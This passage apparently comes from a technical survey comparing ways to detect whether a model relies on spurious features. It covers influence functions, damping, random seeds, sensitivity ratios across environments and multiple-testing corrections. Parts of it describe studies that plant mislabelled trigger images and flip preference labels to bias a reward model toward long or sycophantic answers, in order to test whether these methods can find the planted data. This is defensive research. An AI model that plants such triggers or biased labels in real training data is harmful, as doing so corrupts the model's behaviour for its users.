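Using all the validation pairs worked less well than using only the targeted set, though it still detected flipped labels. Because losses add, a training pair's influence on the full set is the sum of its influences on the targeted pairs and on the rest. Effects that come from length largely cancel in this sum, presumably leaving the harm that a wrong label does to the model's general judgment of quality. A tester with an ordinary validation set is therefore mostly searching for bad labels of any kind, and may overlook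 the ones behind a particular bias. But the tester must already suspect the bias to build a targeted set.

The size of the validation set mattered much less. Averaged over five trials, the AUC levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy.

The source of the validation pairs mattered a lot. When Min and colleagues replaced their validation set with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, another preference collection, again choosing pairs where the shorter answer was better, the AUC dropped to 0.620. The set was large enough, so the likely cause is the difference in content. HelpSteer2 prompts range from single keywords to long instructions, and a newer model wrote the answers, while the training data mostly contain simple questions. Min and colleagues conclude that influence still works across such differences. But it kept almost no advantage over using the reward model's low confidence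 in a label, which requires no validation set and had an AUC of 0.616 on the same task.

### Which layers enter the calculation

Ye and colleagues measure the influence of whole environments using only the head, the last part of the network. They report that this made the calculation up to 2,000 times faster, and that the correlation with accuracy in new environments "could be even higher". They say this in a single sentence and give no table comparing the head with the full network, so the claim of a higher correlation is less well supported than the speedup.

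Computing influence through the head alone is fast because the head's Hessian is small. A head that turns 256 hidden features into one output has 257 parameters, counting a constant, so its Hessian has about 66,000 entries and a computer can invert it exactly in moments. Computing influence through the whole network would require one of the approximations for large models, and usually heavy damping as well.

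Ye and colleagues also have a reason to expect better results from leaving the feature extractor out of the calculation. The extractor may have to adjust differently in each environment even when the model uses only core features. For example, finding a cow's outline against dark forest takes different adjustments from finding it against bright sand. If the calculation included the extractor, these harmless differences would count as instability, and they could outweigh the head's contribution because the extractor has many more parameters.

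The risk of using only the last layer is clearest when a test ranks individual training examples. Two pictures with the same label, error and hidden features have the same last-layer gradient, so they get identical scores, even if the network recognised the cow in one by its shape and the cow in the other by the grass.

The gradients of different examples also tend to be alike in the last layer. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) measured their average similarity in a convolutional network as 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. The paper argues that scores from late layers suffer from cancellation, where large gradients from different examples offset each other during training, and recommends using the first layer instead.

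Vitel and Chhabra dispute this. They planted errors in eight language datasets, fine-tuned four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and calculated influence separately for different groups of layers. For each group, they removed the 30% of training examples ranked most harmful and retrained the model. They found that the amount of cancellation was an unreliable guide to which layers to use, and that the middle attention layers gave better estimates. Their task was to find corrupted examples, so the best layers for tracing a shortcut could differ.

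The result also depends on how a tester combines scores from different layers. If the scores are averaged, opposite scores from two layers cancel, and a layer with large gradients can outweigh the rest. For each validation example, Vitel and Chhabra ranked the training examples by each layer's scores and added up the ranks. In another version, each layer votes only for the examples ranked most harmful by its scores. Both methods often outperformed averaging.

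Compressing the gradients had little effect by comparison. Min and colleagues reduced each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000, and the AUC for length was 0.800 with compression and 0.794 without it.

### Damping and training checkpoints

The damping $\lambda$ can change which training examples rank highest. Suppose that training picture A shares a common feature with the test picture, such as grass, and that picture B shares a rare one. Suppose also that each training picture's gradient overlaps with the test picture's in only one direction, with overlap $c$ and curvature $h$. Its score then has size $c/(h+\lambda)$.

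| Picture | Overlap $c$ | Curvature $h$ | Score with $\lambda = 0$ | Score with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common feature | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B, rare feature | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.18 |

B scores four times as high as A without damping, but A scores more than twice as high as B with it. A tester who counts how many of the highest-scoring pictures contain grass could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on whether they use damping.

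Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, measured how much hyperparameters matter on handwritten digits, photographs and Wikipedia text. They used the linear datamodeling score to compare attribution scores with the outputs of 50 retrained models. For one version of the influence function, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the agreement. The best values differed between datasets and models, so a tester cannot simply copy them from an earlier paper.

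The settings also interact. TRAK did badly with little damping when it kept 8,192 numbers per gradient. With well-chosen damping, keeping more numbers improved the results. This probably explains the odd finding in earlier work that TRAK got worse when it kept more numbers.

The choice of checkpoint also changes the result. The checkpoint from the fifth pass through the training data gave the best scores for a small network on digits but was a poor choice for a ResNet on photographs. Later checkpoints sometimes gave worse scores, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why.

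Tuning these settings properly requires retraining the model many times, which influence functions are meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues derive a way to choose the damping without retraining. Their method aims for scores that predict the effects of retraining, but these may not be the scores that best reveal a shortcut, as in the word-overlap comparison by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. It would be more relevant to plant a shortcut in similar data and choose the settings that best reveal it.

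Min and colleagues varied the validation set but not the damping. Ye and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using a small head. Their index was still sometimes unstable for models trained with a strong invariance penalty, because some curvatures were close to zero. They suggest repeating the experiment once or twice when this happens.

### Random seeds

Retraining the same model can also completely change its influence rankings. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small image networks to tell 0 from 1, or the letter A from B, on about 1,000 images or fewer. They varied the starting parameters and the order of the training data, then correlated the same images' influence scores between models. They then averaged the scores over each of two separate sets of 20 models and correlated the averages.

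| Score | Digits: single models | Digits: averages of 20 | Letters: single models | Letters: averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual leave-one-out retraining | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| TracIn | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The influence function's scores were nearly unrelated between models, and averaging did not help. Actually retraining without an image also gave unstable results, so the approximation is not the only problem. These networks were 95–100% accurate, so removing one image probably changed the loss so little that the images were ranked by chance.

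Stable scores can still be wrong. K and Søgaard added a small trigger to some training images and gave them the wrong label, then checked whether those images had the most influence on test images with the trigger. For the letters, only the cosine and two versions of TracIn identified them. Representer point selection failed even though its averaged scores had a correlation of 0.94.

K and Søgaard recommend averaging over models, which makes sense for studying a training recipe. But an average over 20 other models could hide whether one finished model relies on grass, since models trained in the same way can rely on different features. The individual top-ranked pictures could also change while the share that shows grass, which a tester would usually report, stays much the same. K and Søgaard did not test this, and Min and colleagues did not vary the training seed in their ablations.

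### How sensitivity is compared between environments

For the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio, the first choice is whether to normalise the variance of a feature's sensitivity at all. Without that step, features that the model uses heavily tend to look unstable, because doubling a feature's weight quadruples the variance. Here are two invented features:

| Feature | Sensitivity in two environments | Variance | Variance divided by squared mean |
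|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily used, nearly stable | 10.0 and 10.4 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Lightly used, unstable | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The raw variance ranks the first feature as less stable, while the ratio ranks the second as far less stable. The ratio is better at finding features whose distribution shifts. But the first feature accounts for a larger change in the model's output between environments (0.4 against 0.2), so the raw variance is still useful for measuring reliance.

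On the bicycle-hire data, Vlontzos and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 with normalisation and 0.61 without it, and conclude that normalisation makes the method work. But the difference amounts to about one feature among the top seven, and ranking the features at random would give a precision of 0.67.

The second choice is the reference environment, which supplies the replacement values. Suppose a spurious feature has a standard deviation of 1, and three hospitals shift it by 1, −1 and 0. If the third hospital is the reference, the other two are equally far from it, so the test misses the feature. If either of the others is the reference, the remaining two are at distances of 1 and 2, and the ratio is about 0.04.

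Vlontzos and colleagues recommend using the largest environment as the reference, or trying every reference and keeping the highest ratio. Trying every reference is safer under their linear model, because with three or more environments on a line, at least one reference is at unequal distances from the others unless nothing shifts. It would also change their comparison with the IRM penalty, because their ratio fails to detect the shifts 1, −1 and 0 only with the reference they chose. Keeping the highest ratio also picks up more noise from stable features, so the tester has to keep the highest ratio for every shuffled copy too when calculating significance. Vlontzos and colleagues do not compare references on real data.

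The third choice is the model whose sensitivity is measured. In the version based on SHAP values, precision was 0.66 when the random forests explained 95% of the variance within each environment. It rose to 0.75 when Vlontzos and colleagues restricted the forests to explain about 75%. They attribute the lower precision to overfitting, which adds environment-specific noise to the SHAP values.

A tester examining a finished model cannot make this adjustment, because a restricted forest is a different model that may rely on different features. The permutation-based version goes further and uses a separate forest for each environment, so its result describes what forests learn from each environment's data rather than how any one trained model behaves.

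Small environments make the ratio noisier. In theory, the ratio that a stable feature gets by chance is inversely proportional to the number of examples. In simulations, it fell by a factor of 2.4 when the number rose from 2,000 to 5,000, close to the predicted 2.5. It should therefore be about four times as large in an environment with 500 examples as in one with 2,000.

Vlontzos and colleagues advise using the linear version when environments have fewer than about 1,000 examples. They base this on the wine data, where environments were small and the linear version had the highest AUC. But the wine and bicycle datasets differ in much more than sample size, and the linear version's precision on wine was no better than the permutation version's. Taking progressively smaller samples of the bicycle data would test the rule properly, which the paper doesn't do.

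The choice of environments can also change the conclusion. For the group DRO models that Ye and colleagues trained without SUN09, the index was 5.09, clearly above its shuffled baseline. When they left out Caltech101 instead, it was 3.34, about equal to the baseline. The models also differed because they were trained on different data, but a tester would have judged the same training method unstable in the first case and stable in the second.

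### From a score to a verdict

Anyone using these methods has to decide how large a number counts as a finding. When Min and colleagues used influence scores to repair the labels flipped towards length, they tried three cut-offs, reversing half as many labels as they had flipped, the same number, or one and a half times as many, starting with the most harmful. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two columns and the sizes of the validation sets.

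| Labels reversed | Accuracy where shorter is better | Accuracy where longer is better | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47% |
| 3.28% | 54.5% | 42.8% | 44% |
| 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% | 41% |
| 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% | 37% |
| Model trained on the original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 42% |

Reversing the right number of labels produced a model much like the one trained on the original data, and reversing more overcorrected. On real data, the right number is unknown. A tester who judged the cut-offs only by accuracy on the first set would choose the largest and get a model that favours short answers.

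The number of features confirmed in a perturbation test also depends on a cut-off. If Ravuru and Srivastava had required an average change of 7 percentage points instead of 3, they would have confirmed seven features on BERT instead of nine.

If no natural cut-off exists, the tester can compare the score with what chance would produce. For environments, this means shuffling the environment labels $B$ times and recalculating the score each time with the same settings. If $b$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

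$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

With 999 shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.001. The tester must also decide what the shuffle preserves, such as the link between site and label in Spisak's test.

Testing many features makes chance findings likely. Suppose that a program proposes 200 candidate features and the model uses 10 of them. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, meaning that it detects 80% of the features the model does use. The tester can expect

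$$10 \times 0.80 = 8 \text{ true findings}, \qquad 190 \times 0.05 = 9.5 \text{ false findings}$$

More than half of the reported features would be false alarms, even though each test looks reliable on its own. If the list had only 20 candidates, 10 of which the model used, the same test would give 8 true findings and 0.5 false ones on average. A short list of well-chosen candidates therefore greatly reduces the share of false alarms.

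Two standard corrections make the test stricter. Bonferroni's divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings to a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which

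$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and reports the first $k$ features. The table applies both to the example, assuming normally distributed test statistics and effects of equal size.

| Rule | Expected true findings | Expected false findings |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% level | 8 | 9.5 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | about 2 | about 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, $q$ = 10% | about 4 | about 0.4 |
| No correction, then a second independent test | 6.4 | about 0.5 |

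The Bonferroni correction removes nearly all the false alarms but misses eight of the ten features that the model uses. It would also need at least 3,999 shuffles, because fewer cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.00025.

The last row shows the result of retesting the roughly 17.5 findings on new data with the same error rates. Retesting keeps more of the true findings than either correction, but it requires the second test's errors to be independent of the first's. Repeating a flawed edit on new inputs would reproduce the same false alarms, while following an influence ranking with an edit gives a more independent check.

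Vlontzos and colleagues suggest either the Bonferroni or the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for their ratio, and say that neither requires the features to be independent. That is true of Bonferroni, but the usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg holds only when the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. For correlated features, one alternative is to record the highest score among all features in each shuffle and compare every real score with those maxima.

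Correcting for the number of features tested does not account for the number of settings tried. A tester who tries five damping values and reports the most striking result has run five tests. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 23%. The simplest protection is to choose the settings beforehand, using a planted shortcut or a separate part of the data.

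### What each kind of test needs

Which tests are possible often depends on the available access and data. For example, someone who can only query a model cannot compute its gradients, and many datasets have no record of where each example came from.

| Test | Training data | Gradients | Named feature | Environment labels | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of training examples | Yes | Usually | Yes, to interpret the ranking | No | Reporting a feature because it is common in the training data |
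| Perturbation of inputs | No | No | Yes | No | Confusing side effects of the edit with the effect of the feature |
| Normalised Sensitivity Ratio | No, but data from at least three environments | No | No, it tests every input variable | Yes | Reporting a feature that shifts between environments but that the model hardly uses |
| Influence of whole environments | Yes | Yes, for the head | No | Yes | Missing a shortcut that is equally reliable in every environment |
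| Partial confounder test | No, but predictions and true labels | No | Yes, the site or another confounder | Only when testing the site | Blaming the confounder for real differences between groups |
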